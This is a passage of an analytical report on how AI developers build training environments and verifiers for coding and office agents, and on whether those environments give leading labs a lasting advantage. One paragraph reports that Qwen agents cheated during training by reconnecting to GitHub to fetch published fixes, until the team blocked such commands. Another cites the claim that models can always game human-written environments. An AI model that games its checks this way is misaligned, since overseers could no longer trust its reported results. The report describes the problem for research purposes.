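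Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a verifier rewards any attempt that passes, whether or not another model could have produced it. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 learned mathematics this way, without a teacher's worked solutions. To learn this way, an agent needs environments to act in and verifiers to score the results. A copier who wants to overtake the leader therefore has to pay some of the costs that the leader paid, but only from the point where imitation ends. A copier content to stay a little behind may never have to pay them.

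### Practice after light imitation

Raoof and colleagues measured what a short period of practice adds to a model that has already learned from recordings. They lightly trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on GLM-4.7's repairs of artificial bugs from SWE-smith, then applied reinforcement learning with the usual pass-or-fail tests. The reinforcement learning run took 46 hours on 24 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 1,100 GPU-hours.

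| Training of the 8B model | SWE-bench sample | Terminal-Bench stand-in | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Light fine-tuning only | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 trajectories | 24.3% | 15.6% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Light fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 21.7% |

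Reinforcement learning barely improved the raw model, as expected when a model fails nearly every attempt and the algorithm has almost no successes to compare with failures. After imitation, the model sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised its average score by 6.6 points. Most of the gain came from the SWE-bench sample and Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the score on the stand-in barely changed.

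Raoof and his co-authors repeated the same run with eight sources of practice tasks, and the choice of source decided whether there was any gain at all. The best was pymethods2test, a collection of programming-contest problems rewritten as single Python functions with automatically generated tests. A typical solution is about 20 lines long, the student doesn't have to navigate a project or edit several files, and every task uses the same container. With R2E-Gym, a set of tasks in real repositories, the average was 17.4%. With five of the other sources, the average stayed within about a point of its starting value of 15.1%. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about two points, so small differences between sources mean little.

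SWE-smith was among the five, although it had been the best source of recordings for the SWE-bench sample. Practising on SWE-smith tasks may have added nothing because the student had already learned from recordings of the same kind of task. A rising training score can also be misleading. On another of the five, a set of real bugs called inferredbugs, the average reward during practice rose from about 0.21 to 0.46, but the student's benchmark average hardly moved.

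Raoof and his co-authors think that practising on contest problems taught the student a better routine for working in a terminal. Before, it tended to loop between thinking and searching. Afterwards, it explored briefly, made its change and submitted it. If they are right, the student already knew most of what it needed from the recordings and only had to learn to use it.

This is encouraging for a copier because the best environment was also one of the cheapest to build. It required neither a replica of an office application nor an expert to write a rubric. But someone had to try eight sources to find it, and the ranking might differ for a larger or better-trained student model.

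More recordings could have achieved nearly the same result. On the seven benchmarks used to test the OpenThoughts-Agent models, the student that had practised averaged 27.9%, while an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 recordings without practice averaged 27.4%. The student without practice scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 38.9% against 31.9%. The practising student had used about 10,000 recordings and 5,000 practice tasks, so those tasks raised its average about as much as roughly 90,000 extra recordings would have. Both students remained far below their teacher, GLM-4.7, which scores 32.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 against 13.5% for the better of the two. The experiment therefore shows that practice can speed up imitation, but not that it can take a student past its teacher. The team could not afford to repeat it with a larger model.

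### A champion at mathematics that is an ordinary agent

Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 with imitation, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and the results differ greatly between reasoning and agent work. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, mostly on the outputs of other open-weight models. They then ran reinforcement learning on one kind of task after another.

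Training on one kind of task sometimes damaged skills learned earlier. To repair this, the team used on-policy distillation, with the model's best earlier checkpoint for each skill as the teacher. This raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 training steps, compared with 91.0% after 25 steps of reinforcement learning. The limit set by the teacher's ability does no harm here, because the distillation restores and combines abilities that earlier versions of the model already had.

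The finished model performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although it needed many attempts and several rounds of checking its own work. It was much less impressive as an agent. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model of similar size.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 79.3% | 74.8% |
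| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.1% | 40.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 58.9% | 81.2% |

Imitation made the small model excellent at reasoning but mediocre as an agent, even though its fine-tuning data included 125,000 recorded trajectories of software repair and 490,000 of terminal work, several times what Raoof and his co-authors used. Yang and colleagues conclude that future versions need more reinforcement learning on agent tasks and a base model with broader knowledge. Because the base models differ, it is hard to say how much of the gap either change would close.

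Their own attempt at practice achieved little. For the last stage they used public collections of executable coding tasks, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per training step and up to 200 turns per attempt. The model scored 49.8% on SWE-bench Verified before the software-engineering stages of reinforcement learning and 50.2% after them. Nemotron-3-Nano, an earlier Nvidia model built on the same pretrained base, scored 38.8%, so nearly all of the improvement over it came from the new recordings and the earlier stages. Together with the five sources that did not improve Raoof and colleagues' student, this suggests that a copier with nothing left to imitate needs the right environments, which a few public collections may not contain.

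## Generating environments automatically

A copier that has nothing left to imitate and gains as little from public task collections as Nvidia did could buy tasks, usually for $200 to $2,000 each, or have language models build them. Models can easily write simulated workplaces and instructions, but verifiers are harder because a model that misunderstands its own task will write a wrong check for it. Methods of generating environments differ mainly in where the check comes from.

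### Code comes with its own tests

Public code removes most of this difficulty, because the tests that programmers wrote to protect their software can also be used to check an agent's work. *daVinci-Env* (2026) traces this approach to the original SWE-bench. The repair that the programmers accepted shows that the task has a solution. A developer only has to automate installing the project, running the tests and reading the output.

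*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.AI generated environments for its open-weight model of the same name. Z.AI's program sets up each repository much as SWE-rebench's does. Because projects print their test results in different formats, a language model also writes a function to read each project's log and find the tests that belong in the verifier. Z.AI built over 10,000 environments this way, from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. It also adds to the instructions any requirements that the tests depend on, which should reduce the most common fault OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

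The supply of raw material does not limit how many environments can be built. Z.AI collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests for an earlier stage of training, in which the model only reads text. That is roughly a thousand pairs for every environment it built.

The Qwen Team avoided most of the installation work for its 800,000 tasks with injected bugs. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team starts from public collections such as SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, whose containers and tests already work. A model or a fixed rule alters some working code, and the team keeps the altered version only if existing tests now fail and restoring the original makes them pass again. A model then writes an issue describing the fault, and the team removes the test files that expose it. The containers and tests were therefore mostly other people's published work, which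 any latecomer could also use.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a nearly identical number of environments, 807,693, but says they come from real pull requests. It is unclear whether the two collections overlap. A model trained for the job builds each environment, tests its own work and looks for verifiers that an agent could fool. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after training with this method, but it is hard to tell how much the environments contributed without a score from before the training.

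The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, better shows how much such practice helps. Xiaomi trained a coding specialist by reinforcement learning across about 120,000 environments. Of its code tasks, 90,000 came from real GitHub issues and 30,000 paired real repositories with generated instructions. The automatic set-up worked for 70% of repository snapshots in eight languages. Xiaomi's fine-tuned model solved 67.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and its best reinforcement-learning specialist solved 74.2%. Nvidia's practice on public collections had added only 0.4 points to a much weaker model, compared with this gain of 6.4 points.

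Xiaomi also says that practice on code improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. If so, a copier could build environments in whichever domain is cheapest and still improve its model in others. Xiaomi plots the improvement but gives no figures in the text, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company evidently did not rely on this transfer, since it also built 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks in synthetic applications.

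Researchers disagree about whether injected bugs teach as much as real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks from real repositories raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. In the same project, training on SWE-smith's artificial bugs was slightly less useful than training on SWE-Gym's much smaller collection of real ones, and the team concluded that real data is inherently more effective. However, Raoof and colleagues ranked recordings from 95 sources by how well a student model trained on them scored on SWE-bench problems, and SWE-smith came first. The collections differ in much more than the origin of their bugs, so neither result settles the question.

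Another drawback of using public code is that the answers are public too. Injected bugs are especially easy to cheat on, because the repair is the published version of the code. The Qwen Team had removed the links from each repository to its online copy, but as training went on, its agents learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the project again. The team could not cut off the internet, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It now blocks any command that combines the project's GitHub address with a tool for fetching files, and reports finding no more of this cheating in the trajectories it inspected.

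### Working backwards from the answer

Other kinds of computer work rarely come with tests, so developers usually build the check from the same material as the task. For terminal work, Z.AI gives an agent a web page about code and asks it to write a complete task with a container and a test script. The agent runs an automatic validator on the task and revises it until it passes. The validator catches tasks that do not run, but it would miss an error that the agent made in reading the page and wrote into both the instruction and the tests.

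Xiaomi turned questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, into about 30,000 terminal tasks with working containers. It then used pass rates to remove tasks that were too simple or whose results looked unreliable. Stack Exchange is a sensible source because Raoof and colleagues ranked Super User, another site in the network, as the best source of recordings for Terminal-Bench.

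For search tasks, developers can begin with the answer, which makes responses easy to check. Z.AI collected over two million web pages and extracted a network of people, places and other things, linked by their relations. It picks a little-known item, follows several links away from it and has a model turn that chain into a question. Z.AI discards questions that a model without tools answers correctly even once in eight attempts, then questions that an early agent solves in a few steps. Finally, another agent checks that the answer is right and that no other answer fits.

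The Qwen Team uses voting to check tests for short programming exercises. Models write several sets of tests and several independent solutions, and the team keeps the tests on which the solutions agree most. This removes random errors, but if the models misread the exercise in the same way in most of the solutions, the team keeps wrong tests.

A copier has one advantage over the leader here, because it can more easily tell a very hard task from an impossible one. For mathematics and science, Z.AI kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The stronger model's success shows that a problem is solvable, and the copier doesn't need to train on its solution. A developer that already has the world's best model can't check problems this way, so it has to pay people or find some other proof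 that a problem is solvable.

### Writing a whole application

Business software offers neither public repairs nor forums full of tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, generate the software itself. Their generator, Agent World Model, starts from 100 popular website names and has GPT-5 do the rest in stages:

1. The model describes 1,000 applications. Filters keep those in which users create and change records, such as a shop or a customer database, and drop near-duplicates and sites that people only read.
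2. It writes ten tasks for each application.
3. It designs a database with the tables those tasks need and fills it with sample records.
4. It plans a set of tools for the agent and writes the Python code behind them. Each tool reads or changes the database.
5. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after an attempt.

Suppose the application is an online shop and the task is to cancel a customer's unshipped order. The database then needs tables for customers and orders, and the sample data must include an unshipped order. The agent might call one tool to list the customer's orders and another to cancel the right one. The check would then read that order's row to test whether its status had changed.

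The program runs the code after each stage and returns any error to the model, which gets up to five tries to correct it. Databases, sample data and application code each ran on the first try 87% to 88% of the time. The finished applications average 18.5 database tables, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 applications cost $57 in GPT-5 fees, or 57 cents each, whereas vendors charge about $20,000 for a simple website replica.

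Generated software often misbehaves, and a reward based only on the written check's rigid comparison would then penalize an agent for a fault in the application. GPT-5 therefore reads the agent's trajectory along with the check's results, and decides whether the agent completed the task, completed part of it or made an error, or whether the environment failed. Completion earns 1, partial completion 0.1 and everything else 0, so an agent that meets a broken application still gets the same score as one that fails. Z.AI instead leaves out attempts that fail because the environment crashed, which seems better.

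Wang and colleagues used 526 of the environments to train small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's results on three benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data.

| Training of the 8B model | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
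|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 imitating the applications | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| EnvScaler, 191 generated environments | 36.8% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| Agent World Model, 526 environments | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

In the second row, GPT-5 replaces the application, reading each tool request and making up a plausible response. This is easy to set up, but its responses can contradict each other about what the database contains, and the developer pays for a response at every step. *daVinci-Env* describes a similar idea for code, SWE-World, in which a trained model predicts what a container would have returned.

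EnvScaler, a rival generator that starts from existing collections of tasks, did better on τ²-Bench and worse on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that its source tasks overlap with τ²-Bench. That is plausible, but the explanation also favors their own generator. Their model still fails eight out of nine tasks on MCP-Universe, so practice in generated applications has only partly prepared it for real ones.

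Training the 4-billion-parameter model on only 10 environments made it much worse, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further. DeepSeek also generated thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model, but Wang and colleagues note that it published neither the environments nor the program that made them.

GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of a sample of 100 of the environments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in 83%. The two reviewers judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, respectively, compared with about half of EnvScaler's tasks. During training, each of the three models never solved about a quarter of its tasks. If the reviewers are right, perhaps half of those tasks were impossible, and the computing time spent on them was wasted.

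The 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.9% on BFCL with both the written check and the judge, compared with 60.0% with the written check alone and 55.5% with the judge alone. A judge that reads only the trajectory cannot determine whether the database really changed, and a written check cannot account for broken software.

### Office work from real files

Much office work consists of finding information in a disorderly pile of files, which a generated database models poorly. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), researchers at Tencent, a Chinese company, and Fudan University therefore build workplaces out of real files. Their system, WorkForge, starts with professionals describing how they do a job. A teacher, for instance, might describe comparing students' answers with a standard answer, grouping the mistakes and writing explanations. The description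 lists the files the job needs, the decisions it involves and the finished product.

An agent then searches the web for suitable files and downloads them with their folder structure intact. Next, the system inspects the files and records facts about them that a program or a reader could confirm. From the description and these facts, a model writes the instruction, a hidden plan for solving the task, and the verifier. The system checks the plan's main claims against the files before using the plan. One professional's description can produce many environments because different sets of files fit it.

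One of the tasks uses a public copy of a well-known library of stock-market data, with 297 data files in 16 folders. The agent plays an investment strategist who must advise a committee on which kinds of shares deserve more money, and deliver slides, a spreadsheet and a cleaned data set. The files contain traps, such as monthly and annual returns stacked in one table and missing values written as −99.99. The inspection also showed that one set of emerging-market data starts a year before July 1990, the assumed start date for all the international series.

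The verifier for this task has 23 criteria. A program checks eight, such as whether the spreadsheet opens and contains data. A language model judges the other fifteen, such as whether the agent kept annual returns out of the monthly statistics. If a share $S_{\text{prog}}$ of the program's checks pass and the model's average mark is $S_{\text{sem}}$, a trajectory's combined score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{prog}} + \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{sem}}.$$

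At least one of the program's checks looks too strict. It searches for July 1989 as the start of the emerging-market data, but the agent that attempted the task worked out that one of the series it needed has no valid values before July 1992, so a fair comparison has to begin then. A good briefing could give only the 1992 date and fail the check. Coding tests that require a particular function name have a similar flaw, but a single unfair unit test fails the whole attempt, while failing this check lowers $S$ by only about 0.06.

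The team produced 16,665 environments in 40 fields of work, averaging 42 files and 22 criteria each. It had Z.AI's GLM 5.3 attempt the tasks and then trained two Qwen3.5 models on the recordings by supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore show what a student model can learn by imitating a teacher in generated workplaces, but not what it would gain from practicing in them.

| Benchmark | 35B base model, before and after | 27B finished model, before and after |
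|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional documents) | 45.5 → 73.6 | 79.4 → 82.4 |
| APEX (work across office tools) | 5.0 → 21.3 | 25.7 → 29.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam (long autonomous tasks) | 11.4 → 28.7 | 32.7 → 33.9 |
| WildClawBench (long tasks with many files) | 18.6 → 29.9 | 30.5 → 38.5 |
| Claw-Eval (reliable tool use) | 35.4 → 53.3 | 61.9 → 65.4 |

The model with the larger gains was a base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. Some of its 28-point gain on GDPval probably came from learning to follow instructions and use tools. The 27-billion-parameter model, which already had those skills, gained only 3.0 points on GDPval and 4.2 on APEX. It also scored higher on all five benchmarks before any WorkForge training than the base model did afterwards. The right-hand column is the better guide for a copier with a good open-weight model. The team ran all the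 tests itself, mostly with one attempt per task, and its version of GDPval leaves out 19 of the 220 tasks because they involve video, images or similar material.

To compare methods of checking, the team trained the base model on three sets of 1,000 trajectories. Trajectories needed a score of at least 0.7, using the program's score for the first set, the model's score for the second and the average of the two for the third.

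| How the team chose 1,000 trajectories | Agents' Last Exam | APEX |
|---|---|---|
| Program's checks only | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Model's judgement only | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| Average of both | 22.1 | 15.4 |

In a separate experiment, training on 1,000 trajectories picked at random gave a score of about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam. Selecting by either score alone was therefore no better than picking at random, while selecting by their average added more than six points. This is probably because each score misses some flaws. A briefing can contain the right numbers and argue badly, or read well but mix annual returns with monthly ones. Work with a high average usually does well on both scores. The exact margin is uncertain because the team trained only one model per set.

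This differs from short code repairs, where students learned about as well from unchecked attempts as from checked ones. It also strengthens the case for verifiers in office work, although the same automatic process produced the tasks and both kinds of check. Training the base model on the thousand best-checked trajectories gave about 60% of the improvement on Agents' Last Exam that it got from training on all 16,665.

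Longer trajectories helped here too. Training on a thousand trajectories of 41 to 60 turns gave a score of 17.5 on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 13.3 for a thousand of at most 20 turns. Unlike Raoof and colleagues, the team did not equalise the amount of text in the two sets, so some of the difference may come from the extra text in the longer trajectories.

### Skill that stays with the harness

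A student also picks up habits specific to the harness in which its teacher worked. The WorkForge team recorded 8,000 trajectories in Anthropic's Claude Code and 8,000 in OpenClaw, another agent harness, and trained a model on each set. On Agents' Last Exam, which the team ran in Claude Code, the model trained on Claude Code trajectories scored 24.2 and the OpenClaw model scored 16.1. The base model scored 11.4, so training in a different harness from the test lost almost two thirds of the gain. On WildClawBench, which runs in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw model led by 6.2 points. It led by only 2.7 points on APEX, which the team ran in a third harness.

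The Qwen Team found the same with code. Training on more recordings from one harness steadily improved results in that harness, but this carried over poorly to others. Training on OpenHands recordings helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent recordings helped somewhat more in OpenHands. Even the leading models are uneven across coding programs. In the team's own test of whether a model writes tool requests in the format each program expects, GPT-5.2 scored 84% with one program and 14% with another.

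How much of its own history the model can see also matters. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that could see only the last three rounds of its work. It solved 22.6% of τ²-Bench when tested with the same limit, but 9.4% with its full history, which is worse than the untrained model's 15.8%.

A recording made in Claude Code suits a model that will work in Claude Code, so a company with its own coding product would have to record or practise in that product. This is more an inconvenience than an obstacle for copiers, because the company can use the same containers and tests and change only the program around the model. The Qwen Team showed an even easier remedy. With the amount of data held constant, its model's score on SWE-bench Verified improved as the team wrote the tool requests in more formats.

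### What the generated workplaces leave out

Generated workplaces are simpler than real ones, often by design. Agent World Model leaves out logging in, clicking through pages and searching for information. Training in its environments raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the simplest BFCL tasks by 26.7 points but on the hardest by only 1.1. WorkForge, which builds its workplaces from the web, comes closer to real work. When a language model invented the files for the same jobs instead, the workplaces held less than a fifth as many. Still, the files in an average WorkForge environment take up 279 kilobytes, far less than a typical phone photo, and the agent gets no new requests from colleagues while it works.

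WorkForge also depends on files that anyone can download. The team acknowledges that it cannot make its environments as realistic in fields where the material is private or sensitive. Researchers can find stock-market data on the web, but not the emails, contracts and half-finished spreadsheets behind a company's merger. Human experts did little to calibrate the verifiers, which mostly judge the finished product and not the steps the agent took.

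Strong models write better workplaces. Wang and colleagues had three models generate 100 environments each, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review them.

| Model that wrote the environments | Application code that ran | Environments with bugs | Bugs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 89% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 83% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 |

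The open-weight model also judged attempts less consistently. When it scored the same attempts five times, its verdict changed on 24% of them, compared with 9% for GPT-5.1. It is still usable, and its environments were as varied as the others. A copier that can rent a closed model gets better software and more consistent judgements for very little money. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 to judge a training step of 1,024 attempts with GPT-5.

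Copying an agent's behaviour and generating environments therefore help each other. Building an environment is work for a coding agent, which has to install packages, write scripts and run tests. A student that learns those skills from a leader's recordings can build better environments, and practising in them can then improve it beyond the recordings. Xiaomi already runs part of this cycle. It trains specialists in its environments, uses them as teachers to improve a single general model, and describes starting the next round of practice from that model. After one round, the general model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%.

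The same cycle can also preserve mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong way to account for a refund, it will write tasks that require that method and checks that reward it, and models trained on those tasks will learn it too. Real files and existing tests limit these mistakes because they come from outside the model. For tasks in invented software, the only outside check is a second model, which may make the same mistakes.

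Others can now join the cycle without building anything. With *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its October report on a later series of models, Xiaomi published training environments with verifiers, a complete reinforcement learning program, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on MiMo's outputs. Xiaomi intends the small model as a shared starting point for further training, and reports that reinforcement learning in the published environments brought substantial gains in several fields.

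## Whether better environments give a lasting lead

A developer with better environments can keep its lead if rivals cannot obtain what it has, or if it replaces its environments as fast as they catch up. Rivals can generate environments with models they rent or download, and Xiaomi has given away some of its environments. A vendor can also sell the same replica of a spreadsheet program to five labs, but records of how a company's customers use its software stay with that company.

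### Vendors that serve several labs

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies building environments for AI labs. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Investors have kept funding these companies. Bespoke Labs raised money from the venture firms Wing and 8VC and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato's backers include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

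A vendor with several customers can apply what it learns from one to its work for the others. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, which simulates financial work, has four of the top five closed American labs as paying customers, according to its chief executive, Jerry Wu. It is not public whether they buy the same environments. Even if each lab gets its own, the same nine people build them all, and they can use what they learned when one lab's model cheated to write a better grader for the next lab.

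Labs are aware of the problem. Scale AI was once one of their largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it, several labs largely stopped buying from it. According to Kourabi and Patel, they did not want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Some of Scale's staff moved to Meta's own AI group, so this knowledge spreads through people changing jobs as well as through contracts.

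Vendors also sell across borders. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest, supplies Moonshot and Z.AI, and that its environments contributed hugely to the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They cite no documents, but their account is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs buy about half a billion dollars of American data. Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local vendors.

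In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a regular pattern in which a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and the labs close behind them, often Chinese, later buy the same material at a steep discount. He thinks that people who explain Chinese progress mainly by distillation overlook this.

Anthropic may be speeding up the commoditization of environments. Kourabi and Patel say it is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises the vendor on how to build environments. They suspect it wants many suppliers so that environments become cheap. If that works, prices will also fall for other buyers.

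Developers without a budget can use public collections. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect told Sequoia Capital that the company aims to give startups and smaller labs the infrastructure that big labs keep to themselves, including a hub where a community shares environments. According to Barber and Denain, Prime Intellect also pays bounties for new environments. The requests range from versions of well-known benchmarks to questions from textbooks.

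### What an exclusive contract buys

A lab can pay a vendor not to sell an environment to anyone else. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as ordinary ones. An extra copy costs a vendor little to deliver, so the premium suggests that a vendor would otherwise hope to sell to four or five buyers.

Leading labs can afford to buy exclusive tasks. If the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task is for non-exclusive sales, 10,000 exclusive tasks would cost between $8 million and $100 million. Barber and Denain project that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so even the upper figure would be about half a per cent of that.

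An exclusive contract with an environment vendor covers only what that vendor delivers. A rival can ask another vendor for a replica of the same program, or have a model write one. The vendor can also apply its experience to the next customer's order. To deny rivals a whole kind of environment, a lab would have to sign every company able to build it, and new ones can enter cheaply. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that a single researcher with free time could build an environment and sell it to OpenAI or Anthropic.

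This may be less true of the most complex environments. Wing VC's *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market* predicts that labs will soon have enough simple applications and will concentrate their spending on the few vendors that can help with difficult ones. Mergers are already reducing the number of independent vendors. Shao reports that Deeptune raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to join Mercor. A lab could sign exclusive deals with a handful of specialists more easily than with 35 small firms, though Halluminate, one such specialist, has chosen to serve four labs at once.

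The surest way for a lab to keep an environment private is to build it in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing substantially more in-house building. Labs that do this avoid paying the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential, and in some fields, such as AI research, their own staff are the experts. OpenAI is building its own team for human-made data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has hired tutors since it started. No vendor can resell an in-house environment, though it can still leak when employees leave.

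### Advantages that are hard to buy

Records of real use may be more valuable than any environment on the market. Patel and AJ called user behaviour "ultimately the most important dataset". A developer can learn from these records what people ask for and where an agent fails, and so which tasks to build. A company with more customers collects more records, but small companies can benefit too. Kourabi and Patel credit such records with letting Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train competitive models without a large lab's resources.

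Publishing a model's parameters probably reduces this supply. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that anyone can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to its developer. DeepSeek therefore gets no data from a company that runs V4 on its own machines, while Anthropic can learn from customers who let it use their sessions.

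Software makers own another scarce resource, the real applications. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They do not know the terms but think the partners often help create environments or tasks. Other owners resist, such as Amazon, which has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

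Google should have the largest advantage of this kind, but it has evidently not been enough to give the company a lead. Google owns widely used office programs, and its product managers see how hundreds of millions of people work with them. It has also tightened the limits on automated access to Gmail, which makes the program harder for others to imitate. Kourabi and Patel think that internal politics has slowed Google's use of what it knows, and Lambert notes that Gemini 3 had superb benchmark results but hardly matters where companies are trying out agents.

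Experiments in the physical world are the hardest to copy, argues Brian Zhan, a venture investor, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, an abstract for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. He says models can always find ways to game environments written by people, because those environments reflect opinions instead of measurements. He expects the durable signal to come from the physical world, as at Periodic Labs, which tests its models' ideas about new materials by experiment. A single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Kourabi and Patel, and a language model cannot write a substitute for the result. But a laboratory can sell its measurements, and Medra, a company building robotic biology labs, plans to supply them to several model developers.

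Computing power is the largest advantage measured in money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, combined. A smaller developer may have the money for only one training run on 10,000 tasks, while a richer one can repeat it with different sets of tasks to find out which sets improve the agent. Such trials are often the only way to discover that a verifier is faulty.

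Barber and Denain conclude that spending on environments will remain small beside spending on computing. If OpenAI spent the $1 billion on environments that Anthropic reportedly discussed, that would be about 5% of its $19 billion for computing. A well-funded follower could match that amount, which weakens the claim that spending on environments separates leaders from followers. Environments can still matter, because money only partly solves the problem of keeping up their quality as production grows.

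### Whose moat it would be

Not everyone who calls environments a moat means an advantage for AI labs. Sequoia Capital presented Foody's talk at an event for companies that want their own AI models. He described a legal environment that Mercor had built with lawyers from leading firms, and reported large gains on specialised tasks from modest computing power. In such cases, the advantage would belong to a law firm or a bank. But if the gains need so little computing power, a competitor with its own lawyers could achieve them too.

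Wing VC thinks skill in training with environments and verifying them will protect the winning vendor from other vendors. The venture firm Mayfield goes further, and expects competitive advantage to shift from models to environments, simulators and reward signals as models become interchangeable, which would probably hurt the leading labs. Both firms make money when environment companies become valuable, and Wing has invested in one, Bespoke Labs. Bespoke co-founder Alex Dimakis also co-wrote the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, which makes its data and method freely available.

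Wu thinks Halluminate is protected by its ability to keep making its environments more complex, which he regards as the company's real asset. The company tests leading models on financial work and builds environments around their failures. In August 2026 it gave seven models 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. Wu estimates that the complexity of environments has to double every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, which he calls the "Moore's law of environments". Greater complexity can mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files.

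His estimate also says something about the followers. If the complexity that a leader needs doubles every $T$ months, then a developer whose models are $L$ months behind needs only

$$2^{-L/T}$$

of it. With $T = 7$, a developer four months behind needs environments about two thirds as complex as the leader's, and one seven months behind needs environments half as complex. Wu has an interest in a high rate of obsolescence, and "complexity" has no agreed unit, so the numbers are only illustrative. They do explain why Lambert's discount sales make sense for everyone. The environments that the leader has outgrown are about right for the follower, and the vendor has already recovered the cost of building them.

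On this account, a leader can stay a few months ahead for years if it keeps paying for new environments, but its old ones do little to protect its lead. This account also reconciles two statements from SemiAnalysis, the firm for which Kourabi and Patel write. Patel and AJ used the heading "Data is the moat" in their June 2025 analysis. Fourteen months later, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that "nothing stays secret forever" and described a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and a financial model of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has less of a stake in the price of environments than the vendors do.

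Lambert expects the gap to be harder to close in specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, because the tasks are more difficult and the data needed to improve at them is more private than code, which is abundant on GitHub. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he names coding as the one field where open models should stay close behind, because public code and clever verifiers leave so much room for improvement. He also thinks that Chinese labs can keep up for now on any test that they can imitate in an environment. Comparing models on office work is a reasonable way to look for the slowdown he predicts in professional fields.

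### How close open-weight agents come

*Scaling Verifiable Environments*, the paper on WorkForge, includes such a comparison. The table shows part of it. GDPval requires producing professional documents, APEX requires working across several office tools, and Agents' Last Exam requires completing long tasks without supervision.

| Model | Kind | GDPval | APEX | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
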